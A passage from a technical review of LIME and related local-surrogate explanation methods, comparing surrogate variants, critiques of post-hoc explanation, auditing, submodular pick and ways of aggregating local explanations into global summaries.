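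This is good evidence that LIME can find the relevant words in a simple model, but recall measures only whether the right words appear in the list, not the signs or sizes of their coefficients. A two-word explanation of "not bad film" would contain "not" and "bad", for a recall of 100%, however misleading the coefficient for "bad" is. Recall also doesn't penalise wrong words. If a model uses four words, the other six in a ten-word explanation can be any words without lowering recall.

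The result is hard to extend to complex models. A logistic regression adds up the effects of its words and passes the total through an S-shaped curve, so a linear surrogate already has nearly the right form. A large neural network may use every word a little, and the effect of each word may depend on the others. In that case there is no short list of correct words to check the explanation against, so the test cannot be repeated on the models people most want explained.

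### No surrogate is best in every neighbourhood

Han and colleagues place LIME in a family of eight methods that all approximate the black box locally. They write the common problem as

g* = arg min over g in G of E[ ℓ(f, g, x, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from Z

where ξ is the random change to the instance x, Z is the distribution of those changes, and ℓ is the loss. The other methods are C-LIME, Kernel SHAP, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and occlusion, which hides one part at a time. They differ only in Z and in whether the loss compares outputs or slopes. This helps explain why two respected methods can give different explanations of the same prediction.

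They then prove what they call a no free lunch theorem. Let d be the largest error, over all possible inputs, of the best surrogate in G. For any explanation, however well it fits its own neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its largest error is at least d. To prove this, they find an input on which the surrogate does badly and build a neighbourhood around it.

In the glove example, the error d is 0.5. Any linear surrogate's outputs for "both gloves" and "no gloves" must add up to the same total as its outputs for "left only" and "right only". The model's totals are 0 and 2, so the surrogate's errors on the four combinations must add up to at least 2, and at least one of them must be 0.5 or more. If the black box is linear, d is zero and one surrogate can fit every neighbourhood.

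Han and colleagues tested the methods on 100 predictions of a neural network that estimates life expectancy from 20 features of a country. They altered the features that each method ranked as least important and measured how much the prediction changed, so a smaller change was better. When they replaced features with zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input performed best. When they added random noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did, so each group performed best under the kind of change it uses to build its explanations.

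"Which Explanation Should I Choose?" suggests choosing a method that recovers the black box whenever it is linear. For f(x) = 2x at x = 3, the plain gradient gives 2, while a method that switches the feature to zero gives 6. The paper counts only the 2 as recovery, so it recommends gradient methods and C-LIME for continuous features, and LIME or Kernel SHAP for binary features. The 6 correctly measures something else, which is how much the output would fall if x dropped from 3 to 0.

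The objection to on/off samples is stronger for models whose output rises and falls. The function sin(πx) is zero at both x = 0 and x = 1. For an instance at x = 1, a surrogate fitted only to these two points matches them perfectly with a coefficient of zero, but misses the peak of 1 at x = 0.5.

### Quadratic, tree-weighted and piecewise surrogates

One way to reduce the error is to give the surrogate more flexibility. A quadratic surrogate can include products of parts as well as the parts themselves. For the glove alarm, the surrogate z₁ + z₂ − 2z₁z₂ is exact, whatever the sampler. For the review "not bad film", the exact surrogate is

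g(z) = 0.4 − 0.3 · bad + 0.7 · not · bad

In this formula, "bad" lowers the output on its own, and "not" matters only when "bad" is present. The linear coefficients of +0.35 and +0.05 don't show either effect.

Bramhall, Horn and colleagues (2020), in *QLIME*, tried a quadratic surrogate on a model that predicts whether a staffing company will place a candidate. The mean squared error fell by 3.8% for successful predictions and 2.9% for unsuccessful ones. The root mean squared error therefore fell by only about 1.9% and 1.5%, and these results come from a single model. The number of terms also grows quickly with the number of features. For an image with 60 superpixels, a full quadratic surrogate adds 1,770 pairwise products to the 60 original terms.

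MAPLE, the method of Plumb and colleagues, keeps the linear surrogate and uses a random forest to decide which data points it should fit. It works as follows:

1. It trains a forest to predict the black box's outputs on the training rows.
2. It drops each row and the instance through every tree. A row gets more weight the more often it ends in the same leaf as the instance, and less if that leaf also holds many other rows.
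3. It ranks the features by how useful they are for the first split of each tree, and keeps the best ones.
4. It fits a weighted linear regression to these rows and features.

The forest splits where the outputs change, so rows on the far side of a threshold get little weight even if they are close to the instance. If the influential rows all lie to one side of the instance, Plumb and colleagues take this as a warning that the instance is probably near a threshold. When they tried this on a step function, the influential rows switched abruptly from one side of the step to the other.

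One comparison of MAPLE with LIME used eight datasets, with support vector regression as the black box. Every variable was scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and test points were drawn around each instance with a standard deviation of 0.1. The test was repeated with a standard deviation of 0.25.

| Dataset | Features | RMSE at 0.1, LIME | RMSE at 0.1, MAPLE | Significantly better at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
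| Car fuel economy | 8 | 0.282 | 0.150 | MAPLE |
| Happiness | 8 | 0.280 | 0.187 | MAPLE |
| Housing | 12 | 0.366 | 0.206 | MAPLE |
| Red wine | 12 | 0.295 | 0.204 | MAPLE |
| Day | 15 | 0.242 | 0.170 | Neither |
| Music | 70 | 0.326 | 0.304 | LIME |
| Communities | 103 | 0.338 | 0.323 | LIME |
| Crimes | 103 | 0.183 | 0.232 | LIME |

MAPLE had the lower error on seven datasets in the small neighbourhood, and LIME's lead on the crime data was not statistically significant. In the larger neighbourhood, LIME was better on the three datasets with the most features. Plumb and colleagues call that neighbourhood unreasonably large for so many features, because distances grow with each feature that varies. The point is fair, but it makes their verdict on the two methods depend on a judgement about how local an explanation should be.

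In December 2025, Shrestha and colleagues proposed HF-LIME, which combines LEMON's sampling with a piecewise linear surrogate like BMB-LIME's. The surrogate adds up hinge functions, such as max(0, x − t), which is zero below t and rises linearly above it. Products of hinges can represent interactions between features.

Shrestha and colleagues report that HF-LIME's RMSE was on average 64.8% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than LEMON's. The comparison with LEMON is more informative about the surrogate, because both methods draw their samples the same way. The table gives the RMSE at LIME's default kernel width.

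| Dataset | Random forest, LEMON | Random forest, HF-LIME | Neural network, LEMON | Neural network, HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.124 | 0.065 | 0.273 | 0.202 |
| Diabetes | 0.100 | 0.062 | 0.145 | 0.139 |
| Breast cancer | 0.065 | 0.040 | 0.228 | 0.287 |
| Credit | 0.145 | 0.090 | 0.321 | 0.308 |
| Liver | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.297 | 0.269 |

HF-LIME helped the random forests much more than the neural networks, and on the breast cancer network it did worse than LEMON. LEMON had the lower error in two of the 90 combinations of dataset, model and kernel width. Even with hinges, the typical error for the credit network at this width was 31 percentage points, far too large for the explanation to be reliable.

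### How researchers compare the variants

In their survey of LIME variants, Knab and colleagues criticise the many papers that propose a remedy for a known weakness of LIME and compare it only with standard LIME. The QLIME and MAPLE experiments did this, while the HF-LIME experiments also included LEMON. One reason for such narrow comparisons is that half of the variants in the survey had no public code. Researchers who do include another variant often choose S-LIME or BayLIME, whose code is available.

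Knab and colleagues also found that researchers use different measures and often test only some of the properties that matter, so it is unclear whether a new method is better overall. User studies vary just as much in size and tasks. Dieber and Kirrane noticed a similar gap in 2020. Six of the ten evaluations they found used LIME as a baseline, but none set out to assess LIME itself.

Han and colleagues' theorem makes this habit a more serious problem, because a researcher who tests a new method on the neighbourhood it was built for can expect to beat LIME there, even if LIME is better elsewhere. A fairer comparison would cover several neighbourhood sizes and include the best existing variants.

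### Fit against readability

A more flexible surrogate fits better but is harder to read. Tree surrogates have the same drawback. Shrestha and colleagues say their piecewise surrogate is about as interpretable as a linear one, but they measured only its error and did not ask users to read the explanations.

The summary that HF-LIME shows the user may also hide effects that the hinges capture. The method takes each hinge's coefficient as its contribution and combines the hinges that belong to the same feature. For example, the surrogate can represent a line with a slope of 3 as 3 · max(0, x − t) − 3 · max(0, t − x). If the program adds the two coefficients, it gets 3 − 3 = 0, and a feature with a strong, steady effect appears to have none. A plot of the surrogate's output against the feature would avoid this, but the user would then have to read one plot per feature, and more for interactions.

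Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that explanations of a black box "must be wrong", because a completely faithful one would equal the original model and make it unnecessary. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who cannot tell which cases are wrong has no reason to trust it. For high-stakes decisions such as bail, she recommends models that people can understand directly.

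Even close agreement between a surrogate and a model would not satisfy Rudin, because the surrogate can match the model's outputs while using different features. ProPublica journalists fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so their model could give race a nonzero coefficient even if COMPAS never used it. She prefers to call such models "summaries of predictions".

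Rudin also denies that understandable models have to be less accurate. When the data are well prepared and the columns are meaningful, she finds little difference between simple and complex models. A model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. If people mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of COMPAS questionnaires will contain at least one error. When she and her colleagues predicted failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Being able to understand the results and correct the data made a much larger difference.

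Her claim that explanations must be wrong is strongest against a surrogate for the whole model. A local surrogate can match the model exactly in its own neighbourhood without replacing it elsewhere. For example, the lender's decision is constant between 70,000 and 90,000. A user who can query the model can check a doubtful case directly. The objection about race applies to surrogates fitted to real records, as ProPublica's was. Default LIME for tables avoids this problem by giving columns the model ignores a coefficient of zero, apart from random error.

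The case for replacing black boxes also depends on the task. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted an explainer that works on any model because many of the most accurate models are not interpretable and developers need to compare different types of model. Rudin accepts that deep learning has large advantages in computer vision, although she thinks researchers can build some interpretability into those models without losing accuracy. She also acknowledges that a company may lose its profits if customers can see a simple rule. A rejected loan applicant cannot make a bank change its model, so an imperfect explanation may be the only one available.

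MAPLE is a partial compromise because it can also make the predictions itself. When it does, it was at least as accurate as a random forest on seven of eight datasets, and each prediction came from a local linear model that the user can read. But a forest still sets the weights used to fit that linear model, and few people could follow how.

### Checking explanations from the outside

A loan applicant may doubt that the bank's explanation is honest. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) ask whether outsiders could check by pooling what they know. They treat an explanation as a region around the instance and a simple classifier that should match the model inside that region. The auditor has the decision and explanation that each person on a list received, but cannot send the model new queries.

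The local loss of an explanation is the share of real cases in its region on which the simple classifier and the model disagree. The auditor tries to estimate how many explanations have a local loss above some acceptable level. This requires seeing several applicants in the same region, so the number of records needed is roughly inversely proportional to the share of applicants in the smallest region. If a region covers one applicant in 100,000, finding 100 applicants in it takes about ten million records.

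The region that a linear explanation fits can be very small when there are many features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider data on three nested spheres, where the model gives the middle sphere one label and the other two the opposite label. Around any point on the outer sphere, a linear explanation either differs from the model on at least a sixth of its region or covers at most a fraction 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one case in a billion. Because the spheres curve, a linear explanation can fit the model well only in a region too small to contain much data.

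The general lower bound is a worst-case result. For any auditor, there is some model and some set of explanations that the auditor will probably misjudge. Anchors on tables with few columns can still cover enough people for an audit to work. Passing the audit would not prove that the explanations are honest, because a provider can give explanations that match the model's decisions but mislead people in other ways.

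Günther and colleagues reach a related conclusion, that a provider should disclose more than a single gradient. A gradient alone does not, in their sense, narrow down the possible models if the model could be any differentiable function, because the function can change direction immediately beyond the instance. It does narrow them down if the provider also guarantees that the model's slope and curvature stay small, or that the explanation holds throughout a stated region. Günther and colleagues doubt that local explanations in their current form satisfy the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act.

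Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore call for an independent auditor with more access to the model. Letting the auditor query the model freely would by itself remove much of the difficulty. About 400 samples from a region are enough to estimate how often the explanation and the model disagree there, to within five percentage points, however few real applicants fall into the region. But the provider would have to state the region, which LIME's usual chart leaves out. Most of the samples would also be artificial, so the auditor would still not know how often the explanation fails for real people.

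## Combining local explanations into a summary of the model

Someone deciding whether to deploy a model has to judge how it behaves on all its inputs, but a LIME explanation covers only one prediction. Explaining every row of a large dataset would produce more explanations than a person could read. The 2016 paper therefore included a second method, SP-LIME, which selects a few instances whose explanations together show most of the features the model uses.

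### Submodular pick

Ribeiro and colleagues assume that a user is willing to read B explanations. Their selection procedure, submodular pick, starts from a table W with one row per instance and one column per feature. Each entry is the size of the feature's coefficient in that instance's explanation, without its sign. The importance score of feature j is

I_j = √( Σ W_ij ), summed over the instances i

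The procedure then looks for the B instances with the greatest coverage. Unlike the coverage of a rule, this is the total score of all the features that appear in at least one of the selected explanations:

c(V) = Σ I_j, summed over the features j with W_ij > 0 for some instance i in V

Suppose LIME has explained four newsgroup messages, and the user will read two of the explanations.

| | "posting" | "host" | "church" | "faith" | Coverage alone |
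|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Message 2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.16 | 1.0 |
| Message 3 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Message 4 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Column total | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.16 | |
| Score | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | |

Finding the best set is NP-hard, so the program picks one instance at a time, always the one that adds the most coverage. Messages 3 and 4 tie for first place. If the program takes message 3, message 4 adds nothing, because the user has already seen both of its words. Message 1 adds 0.5 and message 2 adds 0.4, so the program takes message 1 next and ends with a coverage of 2.0. The best pair is messages 1 and 2, which cover all four words and score 2.4.

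This greedy method always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. The proof uses submodularity, the property that gives the procedure its name, which means that an instance never adds more coverage to a large set than to a smaller set contained in it. At any step, adding all B instances of the best set would close the whole gap to the best coverage, so at least one of them would close at least 1/B of it, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After B picks, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/B)^B of the best coverage, which is always less than 1/e of it. For two picks the guarantee is 75%, and the example reached 83%.

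The guarantee applies only to the coverage score. A coefficient of 0.001 counts as much toward it as one of 0.35, so the method depends on short explanations. If every explanation of a table lists every column, any single row covers them all and adding a second can't raise the score. Images are also difficult because a superpixel in one photograph has no counterpart in the next. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest comparing properties such as colour histograms, but they left this for later work.

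"Why Should I Trust You?" first tested submodular pick on simulated users choosing between two random forests. The data included ten artificial features that helped predict the class in the training and validation sets but not in the test set. The two forests had almost the same validation accuracy, but their test accuracy differed by at least five percentage points. The simulated user distrusted every artificial feature that appeared in the explanations, then chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on those features. Over 800 runs, LIME with submodular pick found the better forest most often, and its lead over LIME with randomly picked instances was largest when the user saw only a few explanations. However, the simulated users recognised every artificial feature they saw, which real users may not do.

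### The crowd-worker studies

Ribeiro and colleagues then recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk who knew the basics of religion but were not machine-learning experts. The task again used the newsgroup messages on Christianity and atheism, whose headers and author names reveal the class. To measure how well a classifier works outside this dataset, the researchers collected 819 web pages on each subject. They compared a support vector machine trained on the original messages with one trained on messages from which they had removed many of the misleading words by hand.

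| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup test set | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone relying on the test set would choose the original classifier, which does little better than guessing on the web pages. The workers saw both classifiers' explanations of six messages side by side, with up to six words in each explanation, and said which classifier would do better in the real world. The explanations came from either LIME or a simpler method that removes the most influential words until the prediction changes. The messages came from either submodular pick or a random draw. Each of the four combinations had 100 workers.

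Most workers chose the cleaned classifier with every combination of explanation method and way of picking messages. Submodular pick improved their choices considerably, and LIME did better than the simpler method with either way of picking messages. The study does not show how much the explanations contributed, because no group saw the messages and predictions without explanations. It also used only one pair of classifiers, which differed in the words they relied on, and that is exactly the kind of difference a list of influential words shows.

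In the second study, workers tried to repair the original classifier. Ten people each saw ten messages with ten-word explanations and marked words that the classifier should not use. The researchers retrained the classifier without each person's words, which gave ten classifiers. Five new workers then repeated the process on each of these, giving 50 classifiers, and a third round gave 250. None of the workers saw the web pages used for the final test.

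Average accuracy on the web pages rose over the rounds, and it rose more with submodular pick than with random messages. Each round took an average of 3.6 minutes, so three rounds took just under 11 minutes. By the end, workers had removed an average of 200 words with submodular pick and 157 with random messages. They saw at most 300 words over the three rounds, so those using submodular pick removed, on average, at least two thirds of what they saw. Submodular pick may have done better partly because it repeats fewer words and so gives people more to delete.

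Of the 200 words, at least half of the users selected 174 for deletion, and all of them selected 68. Ribeiro and colleagues take this as a sign that users converge on similar, correct models. The accuracy on the web pages supports the deletions, which agreement alone would not do. The 250 final classifiers are not independent, because they all build on the first ten workers' choices. The study also began with a classifier known to be bad, so it does not show whether the same workers would damage a good one by deleting useful words that looked irrelevant.

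### The choice of average

Submodular pick gives the user a set of individual explanations, but many people want a single ranking of the features. The column scores can be used for this, but they rank words by the total size of their coefficients, since taking the square root does not change the order. A common word can therefore rank high through many tiny effects.

The averaging rule can change which features look important, as van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas showed in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models* (2019). They compared LIME's score with two alternatives. One is the average size of a word's coefficient over the explanations that contain it. The other multiplies LIME's score by

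1 − (H_j − H_min) / (H_max − H_min)

where H_j is the entropy of the word's importance across the classes. Entropy is low if the importance falls in one class and high if it is spread evenly, so the factor is 1 for the most concentrated words and 0 for the most evenly spread.

Suppose a classifier sorts messages into 20 newsgroups. The word "the" has a coefficient of 0.02 in 500 explanations spread evenly over the groups, "goalie" has 0.30 in 20 explanations for hockey, and "Zamboni" has 0.40 in only one explanation.

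| Word | LIME's score | Average size | Score weighted by class |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 3.16 | 0.02 | 0 |
| "goalie" | 2.45 | 0.30 | 2.45 |
| "Zamboni" | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.63 |

Each rule puts a different word first. The average favours rare words, since one large coefficient is enough.

To test the rules, van der Linden and colleagues deleted words from each document in the order of the global ranking and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. They used a sentiment model trained on short reviews and a classifier of 20 newsgroups. LIME's score did only slightly better than deleting words at random, and its first few deletions had no more effect than random ones. Both alternatives did much better, with the plain average slightly ahead for sentiment and the class-weighted score ahead for the newsgroups.

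This is good evidence against using LIME's score to rank words, but the test favors the alternatives. It deletes the top-ranked words from one document at a time, so a ranking does better if it puts words with a large effect per occurrence first. A developer deciding which words to remove from the training data might reasonably care more about a word with a moderate effect in thousands of documents.

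Ahern, Noack and colleagues (2019), in *NormLime*, also average over the explanations that use a feature, but they give more weight to explanations in which it dominates. Each explanation contributes

|w_j| · |w_j| / Σ |w_k|, with the sum over all the features k in that explanation

In NormLIME, a coefficient of 0.3 contributes 0.15 if the absolute values of the coefficients in its explanation add up to 0.6, but 0.03 if they add up to 3. NormLIME can also average these contributions separately over the instances the model assigns to each class. For handwritten digits, where each pixel position means roughly the same thing in every image, this produces separate pictures of the pixels that matter for "3" and for "8".

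In an online study, 83 people compared pictures from four methods and voted for the one that best captured the important characteristics of each digit. NormLIME got 939 votes, LIME 438, and two gradient methods 151 and 132. The votes measure which pictures people found convincing, but the network may not use the pixels that make a digit look right to a person. The LIME baseline also differed from the 2016 score in that it took the square root of the summed squares of the coefficients.

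Ahern and colleagues also removed the pixels each method ranked lowest and trained a new network on the rest. Removing half the pixels did not reduce accuracy when NormLIME or SHAP chose them, but SHAP and LIME did better than NormLIME when 60% or more were removed. When the features were the outputs of an inner layer of the network, NormLIME did best throughout. Removing 80% of these features did not reduce accuracy with NormLIME's ranking, but reduced it by 0.3 percentage points with LIME's. Retraining measures whether the remaining features are enough to recognise digits. It provides little evidence about the original black box, because a new network can learn to use features that the original one ignored.

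### Signs

All these scores discard the sign of the coefficients. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues note in *Summarize with Caution* (2022) that many common tools similarly produce a makeshift global score by averaging the absolute values of local scores across the training data.

Dropping the sign keeps opposite effects from cancelling. The next table gives LIME's coefficients for the four age bins, computed with equally weighted samples, for the lender in the example and for a second lender with the opposite preference.

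| Applicant's age | Lender prefers under 50 | Lender prefers 50 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | +0.40 | −0.40 |
| 30 to 42 | +0.40 | −0.40 |
| 42 to 58 | −0.13 | +0.13 |
| Over 58 | −0.67 | +0.67 |
| Signed average | 0 | 0 |
| Average size | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The signed average suggests that neither lender uses age. With equal weights, each coefficient is proportional to the gap between its bin's average output and the overall average. Because LIME's bins are equally full, these gaps sum to zero. The signed average over the training data would therefore be zero for every numeric column of any model.

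The average size shows that age matters, but it is the same for both lenders, so an auditor looking for age discrimination would not learn which age group is disadvantaged. Plotting the coefficients against age solves both problems but requires one plot per feature. Averages can also hide effects on small groups, whether or not the coefficients change sign. If a feature has a coefficient of 0.5 for 1% of applicants and 0 for the rest, the average size of its coefficient is only 0.005.

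### One surrogate for each group

Averaging within groups keeps some of the differences between instances. Hall, Gill and colleagues (2017), in *Machine Learning Interpretability with H2O Driverless AI*, describe K-LIME, which is part of that commercial machine-learning product. K-LIME groups similar rows of the training data with k-means, which sorts them into a set number of clusters around their averages. It then fits a penalised linear surrogate to the black box's outputs in each cluster, using the real rows instead of perturbed samples. The program tries different numbers of clusters and keeps the number with the highest R².

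It also fits one global surrogate to the whole dataset and uses it for any cluster with fewer than 20 rows. Hall and colleagues suggest looking for rows whose local explanation differs sharply from the global one and checking whether the difference is reasonable. According to the product's user guide, *Interpreting a Model*, the clustering normally uses only the most important quarter of the features, up to a limit the user can set, as ranked by a random forest trained to imitate the model.

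The reader gets a handful of regressions, each with its own R². But applicants on either side of the lender's cut-off at 50 can still share a cluster, and therefore a coefficient. Choosing the number of clusters by R² also favours many small clusters if the program computes R² on the same rows it used to fit the regressions.

### Merging rules

Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues (2021), in *GLocalX*, start from local rules, in their experiments those of LORE, and merge them into a short list for the whole model. GLocalX repeatedly takes the two sets of rules that apply to the most similar records, as measured by the Jaccard coefficient. Two operations combine them:

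- If two rules give the same outcome, a join makes them more general. "Deny if age is at least 50 and job is clerk" and "deny if age is at least 40" become "deny if age is at least 40".
- If they give different outcomes, a cut keeps the rule with the higher fidelity and narrows the other.

GLocalX keeps a merge only if a score that rewards fidelity and penalises long rules does not get worse. After merging, it discards the least faithful rules. To classify a record, it uses the most accurate remaining rule that applies, or predicts the most common class if none does.

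Narrowing a rule to remove its conflict with a better one can also remove cases where the two didn't conflict. Suppose the better rule denies loans of at least 10,000 to people aged 25 or over, and the other accepts people aged 20 or over who ask for more than 8,000. Narrowing each condition of the second rule separately leaves it covering only people aged 20 to 25 who ask for 8,000 to 10,000. Only the second rule originally applied to a 22-year-old asking for 15,000, so there was no conflict, but now neither rule applies.

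The next table gives the share of held-out cases on which each summary agreed with the black box, with the number of rules in brackets. Both trees were trained directly on the black box's outputs, and the pruned tree had a maximum depth of four.

| Data and black box | GLocalX | Pruned tree | Full tree | All local rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, neural network | 91.2% (5) | 90.8% (28) | 91.7% (1,068) | 88.0% (6,838) |
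| COMPAS, random forest | 87.0% (6) | 88.6% (30) | 90.6% (452) | 65.8% (1,515) |
| Tax fraud, random forest | 85.4% (26) | 83.6% (28) | 85.3% (976) | 79.4% (2,013) |
| German credit, random forest | 78.6% (2) | 79.6% (28) | 83.0% (76) | 76.6% (210) |

Merging local rules helps, since the resulting short lists agreed with the model more often than the full set of local rules did. A rule that holds near one defendant can be wrong for another who meets its conditions. The case for starting from local rules is weaker. Across eight combinations of data and model, GLocalX had higher fidelity than the pruned tree in four and lower in four, but it usually needed far fewer rules. It also works without the original data if the user can estimate how the features are distributed, and its fidelity then drops by at most about three percentage points.

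### A few local models to stand for the whole

Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025) noticed in *ExplainReduce* that the surrogate for one instance often predicts the black box's output well for many others. For example, if a model's output falls steadily up to some point and then rises steadily, two straight lines can replace hundreds of local ones. ExplainReduce generates a large set of local models, measures each one's error on every item in the data, and selects k of them, called proxies.

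The user can choose the k proxies that leave the fewest items without an acceptable model, those with the lowest average error when each item uses its best proxy, or a set that balances the two goals. All three objectives are submodular when stated as a gain in coverage or a reduction in error, so greedy selection has the same 1 − 1/e guarantee as submodular pick. In practice, with 100 LIME explanations and five proxies, the greedy method exceeded this guarantee, reaching 97% to 99% of the best possible coverage on average. Its error was 1.25 to 2.1 times the minimum on the training data, but at most 1.2 times the minimum on test data.

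Across 12 datasets, about five proxies were usually almost as faithful on new data as 500 local explanations, and sometimes more faithful. Seppäläinen and colleagues also compared ExplainReduce with submodular pick, GLocalX and the integer programming method from *Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction* (2020). ExplainReduce matched or beat the others in almost every comparison, although GLocalX was slightly ahead on one dataset. ExplainReduce and submodular pick took seconds, while the other two took hundreds or thousands of seconds.

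On the income data, however, a single linear model for the whole dataset had a lower error on new people than even the full set of local models. It was acceptable for only about 60% of the people, while the proxies covered more. But a person counts as covered if any proxy fits, and the user still has to know which one. For a new person, the experiments used the proxy assigned to the most similar person in the training data, which may be the wrong one. Seppäläinen and colleagues also note that the proxies are selected without regard to where their items lie, so a proxy may apply to people scattered across the data, with no simple way to describe them.

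### Noise and bias in the summary

Combining explanations removes some of their errors. If the noise in one coefficient has a standard deviation of 0.05, the signed average over 100 independent runs has a standard deviation of 0.005. But the runs must be independent. If a user resets the same random seed before every explanation, tabular LIME makes the same draws each time, and the errors no longer cancel reliably.

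Averaging the sizes of coefficients does not remove the sampling noise. A feature the model ignores has a true coefficient of zero, but if its estimates have a standard deviation of 0.05, their average size is about 0.04, whether the user explains 100 instances or 10,000. The feature would rank above one that the model uses with a steady coefficient of 0.03. The remedy is to draw more samples for each explanation. *Beyond Feature Importance* (2026), which compares ways of describing clusters, finds that LIME's sensitivity to sampling makes it harder to combine its explanations into patterns for a cluster. ExplainReduce is partly protected because it checks every local model on many items and is unlikely to select a badly estimated one.

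Bias from the bins or the sampling affects every explanation in the same direction, so averaging more explanations does not remove it. The average age coefficient for a thousand applicants between 42 and 50 is still −0.13, although the lender favours all of them. K-LIME avoids the bins and the artificial samples. But because it uses only real rows, in the rail pass example it would attribute the effect partly to age and partly to pension in every cluster that contains both kinds of customer.
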